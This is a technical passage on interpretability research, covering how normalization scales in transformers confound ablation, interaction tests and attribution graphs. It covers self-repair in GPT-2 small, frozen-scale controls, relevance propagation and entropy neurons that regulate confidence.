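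The negative heads suppress the indirect object because the name movers predict it, so ablating the name movers makes the negative heads subtract less. To measure how much this adds to self-repair, McDougall and colleagues recorded each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after the ablation. The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39 percent of the summed change.

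This 39 percent cannot be compared with or added to the 30 percent for the scale. The 39 percent is a share of the changes in later heads on one task, and the sum does not include the final rescaling. The 30 percent is a share of each head's DLA on general text.

Backup heads respond in the opposite way, attending less to a name when the name movers copy it and more when the name movers are absent. They raise the logit of whatever name they attend to. McDougall and colleagues tested which part of the name movers' output controls this attention. They ablated the name movers and head 10.7, then passed part of the resulting change to the later heads' queries, which determine where those heads attend. In one test they passed on only the part along the indirect object's unembedding direction, and in the other they passed on everything except that part. They froze the layer normalization scale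 at its original value in both tests.

Leaving out the unembedding direction made little difference for most backup heads, so they must respond mainly to something else the name movers write. The scale was frozen, so they could not have been responding merely to a shorter residual stream. At least some of the apparent backup behavior on this task therefore reflects communication between heads.

### Evidence from newer models

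Ahmad and colleagues tested the role of the scale in Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, all of which use RMSNorm. In each model, they swapped the activations of the main verdict neurons in their true-or-false task and measured how much the contribution of one later neuron changed. A change in scale alone would have multiplied that neuron's original contribution by the ratio of the old scale to the new one. This rescaling accounted for at most 4.5 percent of the change in any of the three models.

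The highest figure comes from Qwen. On true statements, one neuron lowered the correct answer's margin by 2.86 logits in the intact model and raised it by 4.08 under the strongest disturbance, a change of 6.94. The residual stream vector was longer under the disturbance, so the final rescaling multiplied every fixed contribution by 0.89. That alone would have reduced the neuron's negative effect by 0.315 logits, or 4.5 percent of the change.

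The 4.5 percent figure is much lower than 30 percent, but it does not contradict Rushing and Nanda. Removing an output shortens the stream more reliably than swapping an activation does. Also, Ahmad and colleagues calculated how the scale changes one neuron's contribution, whereas in self-repair the scale amplifies the entire remaining logit. After an ordinary swap on false statements in Gemma, the stream was shorter by a factor of 1.08 and the correct answer still led by 2.80 logits. About 0.21 logits of that lead came from the rescaling (ignoring Gemma's final cap on its logits), and the 4.5 percent figure does not include this.

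Their main result supports an account like anti-erasure. When they varied the strength of the true-or-false signal in steps, the contributions of later neurons and attention directions changed roughly linearly. A backup that activated only after a failure would instead show no change at first and then a sudden jump. Of 81 later directions they tested across four models, including Mistral-7B, 52 reliably opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. The opposition was already present in the intact model, and weakening the signal reduced it.

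Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair has one explanation, while Rushing and Nanda consider a single mechanism unlikely. The straight-line result is strong evidence of how these later components respond on one task. It doesn't cover the rescaling that follows a deletion, since self-repair occurs even for a last-layer Pythia head, which has no later component to oppose it.

### Avoiding zero ablation or freezing the scale

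Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair served a purpose in the model. They now regard the part caused by the final rescaling as a side effect of the arithmetic, and suspect that other apparent self-repair may also arise because ablations put a model into states that did not occur in training. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, which generally changes the length of the residual stream the most, or freezing layer normalization during the ablation, and they also suggest path patching.

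Avoiding zero ablation reduces the problem but does not remove it, since the scale still shrank under resampling on more than 90 percent of the selected tokens. How much it helps also depends on the head. In GPT-2 small, zero ablation had an unusually large effect on the scale for head 11.3, but not for head 11.10.

Freezing the scale removes the rescaling, but it creates normalized vectors that no input text produces in the unmodified model. Apart from the learned gain and bias and the tiny constant $\varepsilon$, LayerNorm always produces a vector of length $\sqrt{d}$, which is 27.7 in GPT-2 small. If an ablation shortens the residual stream vector by 5 percent and the scale stays frozen, the normalized vector has a length of only 26.3.

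Freezing the scale at the final normalization does little harm. Only the unembedding and the softmax follow, and the unembedding is linear, so the unusual length can't cause abnormal behavior in a later component. The resulting logit just leaves out the amplification that the live model would apply. Freezing the scales inside the network is riskier, because attention heads and MLPs then receive vectors of a length that never occurred in training. A change in their output could be caused by that length instead of by the missing component.

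## Experiments that freeze the scale to test a claimed interaction

If an interaction comes from a shared normalization scale, it should disappear when the scale cannot change. To test this, a researcher runs the intact model and saves the scale at every normalization step and token position, then repeats the four runs of the interaction test using the saved scales instead of computing new ones. All four runs must use scales from the intact run. If the runs without $A$ used a scale saved after $A$'s removal, the divisor would depend on $A$ again and the spurious interaction would return.

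Freezing the scale leaves the softmax untouched, so the control needs effects measured in logits or logit differences.

### Freezing one scale or all of them

Which scales we freeze can change the answer. In the earlier example, $a = b = (2,0)$, $e = (0,3)$ and $w = (10,0)$. A later neuron activated only if its normalized input exceeded 0.9, which happened only when both $a$ and $b$ were missing. Suppose the neuron writes $(1,0)$ when it activates.

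| | Intact | Without a | Without b | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scales live | 8 | 5.547 | 5.547 | 3.162 | −0.068 |
| Final scale frozen | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| All scales frozen | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

With live scales, two effects of normalization nearly cancel, one at the final step and one at the neuron's input. The effects of $a$ and $b$ therefore almost add, and a researcher would report no interaction. Freezing only the final scale removes the effect at the final step and leaves an interaction of −2, which comes from the neuron's response. Freezing the inner scale too keeps the neuron's input at 0.6, so the neuron stays inactive and the interaction is exactly zero.

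An interaction that remains when only the final scale is frozen may therefore still come from a scale inside the network. If it remains when every scale is frozen, some later component must be responding to the directions that $A$ or $B$ wrote along. The drawback of freezing every scale is again that inner components receive vectors of unusual length.

### Scoring a head by how much its effect grows

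*Conditional Co-Ablation* includes a freeze of every LayerNorm in GPT-2 small, on the indirect object task. Its method starts from a set $\mathcal{S}$ of heads already known to matter, here the three name movers, and looks for heads that matter more once $\mathcal{S}$ is gone. For a candidate head $u$, let $\delta_u$ be the list of logit changes from removing $u$ alone, and $\delta_{u|\mathcal{S}}$ the list from removing $u$ after $\mathcal{S}$. The score is

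$$\mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|\mathcal{S}}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over prompts. A backup that does nothing until the name movers fail gets a positive score. A head with a large but unchanged effect scores zero.

The probabilities in this formula are fixed weights from the intact run, so the softmax cannot produce a nonzero score when the logit effects add, but the normalization scale still can. With two tokens, $\mathcal{E}$ is proportional to the square of the change in the logit difference. In the example without the neuron, the square of $a$'s effect grows from 6.0 to 30.8 when $b$ is removed, so $a$ gets the score of a strong backup. Freezing the scale reduces that score to zero.

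The change in $u$'s effect contains its interactions of every order with the removed set. An interaction among three heads is the effect of removing all three, minus the three pair effects, plus the three single effects, and larger groups continue this alternating pattern. These definitions make any joint effect equal to the sum of all the interactions within the group, counting single effects as interactions of order one. Subtracting the joint effect of $\mathcal{S}$ from that of $\mathcal{S}$ and $u$ together cancels every term without $u$ and leaves

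$$\delta_{u|\mathcal{S}} = \delta_u + \sum_{s} I_{u,s} + \sum_{s<s'} I_{u,s,s'} + \cdots$$

With three name movers, the growth is the sum of seven interactions: three between pairs of heads, three among triples and one among all four. The method doesn't measure any of them separately.

Higher-order interactions mattered little for finding backups. A version limited to pairs ranked backups almost as well, although it needed 567 passes through the prompts instead of 283. The sum includes interactions from every cause, so the researchers needed a separate control for the scale.

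### The backup heads with every scale frozen

On these prompts, GPT-2 small favored the correct name by 2.57 logits. The table shows how much this margin dropped when each group was zero-ablated with live scales.

| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The earlier ratio of 1.9 comes from the last row. If the name movers and the backups are treated as two components, their interaction is $1.30 - 0.28 - 0.30 = +0.72$. The paper doesn't report these figures with the scale frozen, so some of the 0.72 could come from rescaling.

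The final scale alone could produce a considerable interaction. In the intact model, the name movers directly contributed 2.52 and the backups 0.57. If removing either group shrank the residual stream's norm enough to enlarge every other contribution by 10 percent, the interaction would be about 0.3 even if no head changed its output.

The researchers ranked heads by their scores, both with live scales and with frozen ones. They summarized each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for a random ranking. The AUC was 0.941 with live scales, 0.983 with frozen scales, and 0.978 with the means frozen as well. The last two figures should be close because subtracting the mean is linear.

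Pairing each of the 8 backups with each of the 133 other candidates gives 1,064 pairs. The live ranking put about 63 of them in the wrong order, and the ranking with frozen scales about 18. With only 8 backups, this improvement is less certain than it looks, and the bootstrap interval for the live AUC, 0.885 to 0.986, includes the frozen value. But the control was meant to test whether the ranking would collapse with frozen scales, and it did not.

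Freezing the scales reduced the growth in the backups' scores from 0.076 to 0.062, so rescaling had supplied 19 percent of that growth. The other heads' average growth fell from almost zero to −0.030, so rescaling had raised their scores by even more on average.

The formula may explain why this blurred the ranking. If a shorter stream multiplies every head's effect by 1.05, each score rises by about 10 percent of the head's original squared effect. Heads that already had large effects gain the most, and inactive backups gain very little. The negative scores under freezing also make sense, because some other heads work by influencing the name movers and matter less when the name movers are missing.

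### Other evidence that the backups respond

Two more measurements bypass the final scale. After the researchers removed the name movers, the backups' output vectors grew by 15 percent on average, while those of randomly chosen heads grew by less than 1 percent. When the researchers also held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

The backups' combined direct contribution also rose, from 0.57 to 1.68, but part of this change is rescaling, because each run divides by a different final scale. The combined contribution of all the remaining heads went from −0.77 to +0.39. Rescaling cannot explain that change, because dividing every head's contribution by the same positive number cannot change the sign of their sum.

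A further control tested whether any comparable disturbance would reveal the backups. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the researchers kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, overall change in the logits and depth in the network. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of about 0.40, so it did not reveal the backups. But the sets were not matched on the change in the stream's length, so removing one may have rescaled the stream less than removing the name movers did. The frozen-scale ranking is therefore the better evidence against rescaling as the source.

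This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's figure of around 30 percent, which measures the size of a loss. The AUC measures which heads gain importance, and a boost shared by nearly all heads can leave their order mostly unchanged.

### A larger interaction measured with a live scale

The backups are not the strongest interaction partner of the name movers. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, removed whole groups of heads from GPT-2 small, using 128 pairs of names in eight sentence patterns. Under mean ablation, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.304, and removing the two negative name movers raised it by 2.270. Removing both groups raised it by only 0.136. Counting drops as positive, the interaction is

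$$-0.136 - (0.304 - 2.270) = +1.830,$$

with a 95 percent interval of 1.57 to 2.08. Zero ablation gave 1.681. The interaction between name movers and backups was about 1.08 under mean ablation and 1.27 under zero ablation.

The positive sign comes from copy suppression rather than backup, since the negative heads have less to suppress once the name movers are gone.

Erramilli lists layer normalization among the reasons one component's effect can depend on another's. But the experiment, as described, replaces the heads' outputs and measures the new logit difference without fixing the scale. The 1.830 figure therefore probably includes whatever the scale contributes.

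That contribution should be small for this pair. Removing one group rescales the direct contribution of the other, and the two groups push the logit difference in opposite directions, so the changes nearly cancel. If their contributions are roughly 2.5 and −2.3, a 10 percent rescaling in each case adds 0.25 and subtracts 0.23. Rescaling would also usually produce the opposite of the observed pattern. Removing the negative heads raised the logit difference by 2.270 with the name movers present and by 0.440 without them. If the negative heads still wrote the same vectors, removing the name movers would have to make the stream about five times as long, but removing components usually shortens it.

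The argument is weaker for the name movers and backups, because both favor the correct name and their rescaled contributions add together. Repeating the experiment with the scale frozen would be more informative for this pair. It would also help interpret the interaction among all three groups, which was 0.319 under mean ablation and 0.601 under zero ablation. Zero ablation generally changes the length of the residual stream vector more, so the scale may account for some of this difference.

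Good predictions cannot replace the control of freezing the scale. Erramilli also removed 239 subsets of these heads, fitted models to the results, and tested them on held-out subsets. A model that added up the groups' effects explained 75 percent of the variance. A term for the interaction between name movers and negative heads raised this to 89 percent, while one for name movers and backups raised it only to 77 percent. These gains show that the interactions recur across subsets, but an interaction caused entirely by the scale would recur too.

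Even when the normalization scale is free to vary, the interactions it produces can be too small to notice. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an additive model explained 98.3 percent of the variance in a measure of refusal on held-out interventions, and adding pairwise terms brought no detectable improvement.

### Fixing component outputs instead of the scale

Researchers can also locate an interaction by holding constant what components write. *Shared Relations, Specific Choices* (Shu, 2026) does this in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. Each prompt gives two facts, such as that Lina is red and Niko is blue, and asks about one of the people. Shu changed the strength of a middle-layer direction that represents how the two colors are combined, and measured whether this helped the model choose the color of the person asked about. The average effect was positive in Qwen and negative in Llama.

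To trace the effect, Shu clamped later components by resetting their outputs at the final position to their values from the unedited run. In Llama, paths through attention alone lowered the preference for the right answer, while paths through both attention and MLPs partly offset this.

A path through both the attention layers and the MLPs is an interaction. A researcher can isolate it with four runs, clamping the attention layers, the MLPs, both or neither. But clamping does not fix the scale of the final layer normalization, which shifts with any output that can still change. After a large edit, the attention layers and the MLPs would both shift this scale, so they could appear to share a path even if the changes in attention had no effect on the MLPs.

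For a very small edit, the final scale can change the size of each path's contribution but cannot create a joint path. The change in a logit is then the gradient at the final step multiplied by the change in the stream. Clamping restores the unedited outputs, so the gradient is the same in all four runs, and the contributions of attention and the MLPs add unless one reads the other's output. Shu describes the measured gains as local, which means they concern small edits. Larger edits would also require freezing the final scale, and the inner scales can link attention and the MLPs in either case.

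Shu's comparison of prompts raises another problem that freezing does not solve. All the prompts share the direction, and Shu shows that a small edit along it has no effect on the choice if the model is equally sensitive to the edit in every condition. Sensitivity depends partly on the final scale, and each frozen run keeps its own prompt's scale, as in the earlier comparison of DLA scores between prompts.

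### Small models that count evidence with the scale

Freezing the scale can also remove part of a calculation the model has learned. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, trained 45 two-layer transformers with 4,051 parameters each. The training sequences consisted of groups of three tokens, one for a cause and two for its effects, in random order. Each token had the value plus or minus. An effect matched its cause with probability $p$, which was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 depending on which set of tokens the group used.

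When both effects come first, the model has to infer the cause. By Bayes' rule, each effect adds $\lambda = \log(p/(1-p))$ to the log-odds of the value it supports. With $p = 0.8$, one plus gives log-odds of 1.39 (a probability of 80 percent), and two pluses give 2.77 (94 percent).

This doubling does not appear in the residual stream after the attention step, because attention roughly averages the two effect tokens, and the average of two plus signs points as far toward plus as a single plus sign. Most of the increase comes from the final LayerNorm, because adding the second effect makes the stream shorter.

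The stream gets shorter because each token also carries a vector that identifies it as the cause, the first effect or the second effect. After centering, these three vectors sum to zero, so the average of any two is minus half of the third. Suppose each has length 1 and the evidence for plus is a component of 0.2 at right angles to them. The stream's length is then 1.020 after one effect and 0.539 after two. The evidence component is 0.2 in both cases, but dividing it by the smaller length makes it 1.89 times as large after two effects as after one.

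Mohammadpour and Franke split the measured increase in the same way. Leaving out the constant from the LayerNorm bias, the ratio of the log-odds after two matching effects to the log-odds after one is

$$\frac{\text{log-odds}_2}{\text{log-odds}_1} = \frac{N_2}{N_1}\cdot\frac{S_1}{S_2},$$

where $N$ is what the components wrote toward the answer, before division, and $S$ is the scale. The second factor accounted for most of the increase. For one set of tokens in each model, training never asked for the cause after both effects. There, the squared scale fell by only 67 percent as much as for the other sets, and the log-odds after two effects came out below $2\lambda$.

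This split is calculated from measured values, without a run that holds the scale fixed, but an intervention supports it. The researchers added the same amount of evidence to the stream after the attention step, first after one effect had appeared and again after two had. The log-odds moved further in the second case, by a factor close to the ratio of the two scales.

If a researcher froze the scale at its value with both effects present and then removed one effect, the log-odds would barely change, because the components write about the same amount of evidence either way. If the model instead recomputed the scale, the log-odds would fall by nearly half, close to what Bayes' rule requires.

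## Attribution methods that hold every normalization scale fixed

Many attribution methods freeze the normalization scales by definition, whereas in an ablation experiment freezing them is an optional control. Direct logit attribution freezes only the final scale, so it covers only what a component writes directly to the output. A method that also credits a component with its effects through later heads and MLPs has to pass through the normalization step before each one.

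With its scale fixed, a LayerNorm is a linear map that centers a vector and divides it by a constant. Applying it to each component's contribution separately and adding the results therefore gives exactly the same output as applying it to their sum. An attention head also becomes linear if we freeze its attention pattern, the weights that determine how much it takes from each earlier position. On the input that supplied the frozen values, these linear steps reproduce the original activations, so the contributions add up to what the model computed.

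In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), He, Ge and colleagues held the normalization scales fixed in a six-layer transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. They wanted to trace circuits without ablations, which can push a model into states it doesn't normally reach and trigger self-repair. They justified the fixed scales by arguing that LayerNorm is approximately linear.

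### How an attribution graph is built

MLPs are still nonlinear when the normalization scales are fixed. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace them with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to predict the MLP outputs from the residual stream. Its units, called features, are mostly inactive on any given token, and many have a recognizable meaning. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

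For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build what they call a local replacement model.

| Part of the original model | Treatment in the local replacement model |
|---|---|
| MLPs | Transcoder features, plus a constant that corrects the remaining error |
| Attention patterns | Fixed at their values on this prompt |
| What heads copy from each position | Unchanged, and linear once the patterns are fixed |
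| Normalization scales | Fixed at their values on this prompt |

The only nonlinear step left is each feature's activation threshold. On the original prompt, the replacement model gives exactly the same logits as the underlying model. Each edge in the graph runs from a source $s$ to a later feature or logit $t$ and has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ sums all the linear paths between the two. The researchers compute these weights with a backward pass that treats the scales, attention patterns and MLP outputs as constants. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. The researchers then prune the graph, which typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and lowers the share of the behavior it explains by 20 percent.

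For example, an 18-layer research model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65 percent probability. In the attribution graph, features for "plays" and "sport" promote sports in general, while features for Michael Jordan promote basketball and suppress football. Suppressing either group affected the output strongly and the other group less, as we would expect if the two groups act along parallel paths.

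### Checking the graph against the model

The graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues test it by changing features in the underlying model. They typically multiply a group's activations by −1, fix the resulting MLP outputs over a range of layers, and run the rest of the model with attention patterns frozen. They point out that this nearly guarantees the effect along a direct edge, because the experiment uses the same linear weights as the graph. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether later features and the output change as predicted.

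A broader test on 20 prompts ablated every feature in the graph and measured how much each later feature changed. The graph's influence estimates had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these changes. Rank correlation compares only the order of the effects, so it could stay high even if frozen scales made many of the predicted sizes wrong.

They also applied the same perturbations to the replacement model and the underlying model and compared the changes in their internal states. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would have an error of 0.4, so the changes may still have been about the same size at that point. The errors compounded over further layers, and the sizes diverged much more than the directions.

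Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing normalization denominators cause the mismatch in size. This is plausible because a recomputed scale grows when a perturbation increases the residual stream's norm, which limits the input to the next layer. With a frozen scale, an oversized perturbation passes on at full size and can grow at each layer. Attention cannot explain the mismatch, since both models kept their attention patterns frozen. But the mismatch was worse with larger transcoders, which frozen scales alone would not explain. Transcoder errors probably contribute, and a recomputed scale might have limited them.

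### Detaching the denominator in relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with an output score and passes it backward, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. The total should stay the same at every layer, and Ali and colleagues preserve it across a LayerNorm by treating the scale as a constant. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the score assigned to a coordinate and $C$ is the matrix that subtracts the mean, their rule is

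$$\mathcal{R}(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{C_{ji}\,x_i}{\sum_k C_{jk}\,x_k}\,\mathcal{R}(y_j).$$

The scale multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Researchers can get the same result without programming this formula. They mark the scale as "detached" in the code, which keeps its value but stops gradients from flowing through it, and then multiply each input by its gradient as usual. Ali and colleagues detach the attention weights in the same way. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that a similar rule works for RMSNorm.

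Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026), in *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization*, derive exactly what detaching changes. They study models that normalize the queries and keys inside attention heads, but their formula doesn't depend on what comes after the normalization. If $q$ is the vector before normalization, $\hat q$ the vector after it, and $\delta$ the gradient that arrives at $\hat q$, then

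$$\text{detached gradient} - \text{true gradient} = \frac{\hat q \cdot \delta}{\lVert q\rVert^2}\,q.$$

The difference always points along $q$. If a component adds $c$ to the vector, detaching therefore changes the component's score by $\hat q \cdot \delta$ times $c \cdot q/\lVert q\rVert^2$, the component's share of the vector's length. At the final normalization, $\hat q \cdot \delta$ is the logit, so this change equals the difference found earlier between DLA and the gradient score.

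*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses the detached rule to estimate the results of activation patching without running a separate patch for every component. It multiplies the change in a component's output between two prompts by a coefficient from relevance propagation, whereas attribution patching multiplies it by the gradient. The paper compares both estimates with real patches on 100 pairs of indirect object prompts in which the two names are swapped. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 large, the correlation with patching was 0.006 using gradients and 0.956 using relevance propagation.

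A frozen scale predicts these patches better even though the patched model recomputes its scales. To see how this can happen, suppose a patch in the earlier example moves the stream from $(4,3)$ to $(0,5)$, with $w = (10,0)$. The stream's length stays at 5 and the logit falls by 8. The frozen scale predicts this drop of 8, while the gradient predicts 4.8 because it extrapolates from an infinitesimal step. Patches between similar prompts may often change the stream's direction more than its length.

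The result does not show how much the LayerNorm rule contributes, because Jafari and colleagues also changed how scores pass through attention, activation functions and gates. A correlation is also unaffected by any error that multiplies all the scores by the same factor.

Other methods differ in how they apply the frozen scale. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses relevance patching and computes the coefficients on the corrupted prompt, so the frozen scales come from that prompt. Jantsch and colleagues multiply each component's input weights by the RMSNorm gain and divide them by the saved scale, then use these "effective weights" to trace a logit backward. When they blanked out input tokens in factual prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their method scored 28.09 (higher is better), versus 8.69 for input times gradient. Again, the two methods differ in more than the scale.

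### The same construction in an image generator

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) extends attribution graphs to FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion transformer that turns noise into an image in four steps. Text tokens and image patches have separate residual streams, which exchange information through a joint attention layer in each block studied.

For one prompt and one denoising step, Mazur and colleagues run the model and save its attention probabilities and LayerNorm denominators. They still recompute each LayerNorm's mean. The model also applies a gain and shift that depend on the denoising step, which are constant within a graph. Transcoders replace the MLPs, with the reconstruction errors added back. Before pruning, the input $h^*$ to a chosen feature then splits exactly:

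$$h^* = b^*_{\text{eff}} + \sum_s A_{s \to *}.$$

The sum runs over earlier features, reconstruction errors, and the original text and image embeddings. The term $b^*_{\text{eff}}$ collects the constants. Each graph explains one feature at one position and one denoising step, so a graph for the next step would use different frozen scales.

Mazur and colleagues test these graphs by multiplying a feature's activation by a chosen factor, usually at all four steps. Everything outside that feature's MLP runs normally, so attention patterns and normalization scales can respond. In one experiment, they tried to override the model's tendency to give an object its usual color. Annotators judged pairs of images without knowing which one came from the intervention. Changing features chosen from the graph corrected the color more often than changing the target feature alone, and destroyed the object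 less often than changing features that merely tended to be active together.

These results show that the graphs can identify useful features even when the scales can change. But the judgments concern finished images, so we cannot use them to check whether the edges have the right sizes.

### Effects that have no edge

A graph with frozen scales has no edge for an effect that works by changing a scale. In the earlier example, a neuron reads the second coordinate of the stream $(4,3)$, where only $e$ writes, and receives $3/5 = 0.6$. The graph would attribute the whole input to $e$ and give $a$ and $b$ no edge, and the attributions would sum to exactly the right value. But removing $a$ changes the scale and raises the neuron's input to 0.832.

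A graph can also contain an edge that has no effect in the live model. Suppose a component writes $(0.8, 0.6)$ into the same stream of $(4,3)$. Its edge to the neuron is $0.6/5 = 0.12$. But this vector is parallel to the stream, so removing it shortens the stream without changing its direction, and the neuron still receives 0.6.

Ameisen and colleagues describe a conjecture by Heimersheim and Turner about how models may routinely use the normalization scale. The residual stream grows from layer to layer, including in the 18-layer model, and they conjecture that this growth makes room for new information. Instead of erasing an old vector by writing its negative, a layer would write longer new vectors, which increase the denominator and so make the old vector smaller after normalization. Later layers would then have to amplify any old information that is still needed. A graph that holds the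 scale fixed would show this amplification but not why it was needed. For the same reason, it would lack edges for neurons that regulate a model's confidence through the final scale.

Freezing attention patterns also leaves out some effects. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where heads attend. A separate analysis can recover some of this effect, and He and colleagues split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. A normalization scale could be analyzed the same way, because the residual stream's squared length is also a sum over pairs of components.

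### Does it matter that the scale varies little?

Researchers usually defend freezing the scales on the grounds that they hardly vary. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* cites earlier measurements in which the scale was similar across ordinary tokens but much larger at the first token of a prompt and at end-of-text markers. It also argues that linearizing LayerNorm probably hides little important behavior, since GPT-2 small can be fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm.

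But the same paper found that the unmodified model does not work with constant scales. Replacing every scale in GPT-2 small at once with an average over a few prompts either made the loss undefined or left it far above 20. The model's loss is normally about 3, and guessing uniformly among its 50,257 tokens would give 10.8. Even if the scale varies little, the model depends on that variation or on the exceptional tokens.

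This failure does not affect an attribution graph's sums on its own prompt, because the graph saves the exact scale for each token instead of an average. Predicting the effect of an intervention is harder because the intervention may change those scales. Suppose an ablation makes every scale 3 percent smaller. A linear path through five later components crosses six scales, counting the final one, so a graph would underestimate the path's contribution by about 17 percent. Many interventions are also stronger than an ablation. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activations to change the output noticeably.

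None of these studies measures how much error the frozen denominators cause. The mismatch that Ameisen and colleagues found also includes transcoder errors, and Baroni and colleagues' figure of 49 percent covers only the final scale. Zhang and colleagues found that detaching the query denominators during training raised a small model's test loss by 0.060 nats per token, but that result concerns learning rather than attribution. To measure the error directly, one could apply the same perturbation to the original model twice, once with the scales frozen and once with them recomputed, while keeping the attention patterns fixed in both runs.

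## When the model uses the scale: neurons that regulate confidence through normalization

Some neurons in trained language models regulate confidence through the scale of the final layer normalization. They increase the norm of the residual stream, so normalization shrinks all the logits and the model's predictions become less confident. If training produced these neurons because they improve predictions, the dependence they create between components is part of how the model works. This is the main objection to treating every effect of the scale as an artifact.

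### Vectors that the unembedding ignores

Katz and Belinkov first noticed neurons in GPT-2 that have large output weights but hardly affect any token's logit directly. They speculated that these neurons add a constant bias to the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues independently found the same neurons and named them entropy neurons, because raising their activation changed the output's entropy more than raising the activation of other neurons did. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the tokens, so a confident prediction has low entropy.

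Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how these neurons act. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so a neuron that keeps large weights is probably useful for something. They searched the last MLP for neurons whose output vector $w_{\text{out}}$ is long but has a low value of

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w_{\text{out}}) = \mathrm{Var}_t\left(\frac{u_t \cdot w_{\text{out}}}{\lVert u_t\rVert\,\lVert w_{\text{out}}\rVert}\right),$$

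which is the variance, across the vocabulary, of the cosine between the neuron's output and each token's unembedding row. A low variance means that the neuron shifts all logits by similar amounts, and the softmax cancels a uniform shift.

The unembedding of GPT-2 small turns the 768 numbers in the residual stream into 50,257 logits, so every direction in the stream could in principle affect the output, though about a dozen barely do. Stolfo and colleagues ranked the directions by how strongly the matrix amplifies them and found that the strength dropped almost to zero around the 755th. The directions after that form an effective null space, where a component can write a long vector without noticeably changing any logit if the normalization scale is held fixed. The entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions.

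Suppose the rest of the model produces a residual stream vector of length 4, and an entropy neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 3 in the unembedding's null space. The total length becomes 5, so normalization shrinks every logit to four fifths of its value.

| Token | Logit without the neuron | Probability | Logit with the neuron | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 86.5% | 4.8 | 79.9% |
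| B | 4 | 11.7% | 3.2 | 16.1% |
| C | 2 | 1.6% | 1.6 | 3.3% |
| D | 0 | 0.2% | 0 | 0.7% |

The tokens stay in the same order, but the entropy rises from 0.46 to 0.62 nats. The neuron raises the loss by 0.08 if A is the correct token and lowers it by 1.12 if D is. The neuron's DLA is zero for all four tokens, and removing it with the scale frozen at 5 would change nothing.

### One neuron's effect with the scale live and frozen

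To test whether real entropy neurons work this way, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated one neuron at a time and recorded the absolute change in loss, averaged over many tokens. They did this once with the final scale live and once with it frozen. (They call the frozen-scale result the direct effect.) The share of the effect that passes through the scale is then

$$1 - \frac{\text{average change with the scale frozen}}{\text{average change with the scale live}}.$$

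Only the final normalization and the unembedding follow the last MLP, so no later component can react to the ablation.

In GPT-2 small, they compared six entropy neurons with 100 random neurons from the same layer on 25,600 tokens of web text. Freezing the scale made no significant difference to the random neurons' effects but a large difference to those of the entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of the live effect. The neurons with the largest share of their output in the null space also had the largest share of their effect pass through the scale.

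The scale accounted for about 80 percent of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 percent in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. In LLaMA2 7B, ablating these neurons changed the entropy but rarely the top-ranked token.

The ratio doesn't strictly divide the effect into two parts, because it compares averages of absolute changes. If a neuron lowers the loss by 0.3 through the logits and raises it by 0.5 through the scale, the live effect is 0.2, the frozen effect is 0.3, and the ratio is −50 percent. A figure of 80 percent is still good evidence for the mechanism, since the ratio can only be that high if the frozen effect is small. The evidence is weaker for Pythia and Gemma, where freezing the scale leaves most of the effect in place.

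Stolfo and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and training explain the variation. They tested one possible cause, dropout, by comparing two versions of Pythia-160M trained with and without it. The unembedding of the dropout version amplifies its weakest ten or so directions noticeably less, which gives it a clearer null space. The comparison covers only one pair of models and examines the null space rather than the neurons.

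### Reduced confidence on repeated text

Neuron 11.2378 (layer.index) is one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 small. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its mean, the loss fell slightly on tokens the model predicted correctly and rose on many of its confident mistakes. For example, after the token "Mes" in one web text, the model confidently but wrongly predicts "otherapy", and the neuron's activation reduces the resulting loss.

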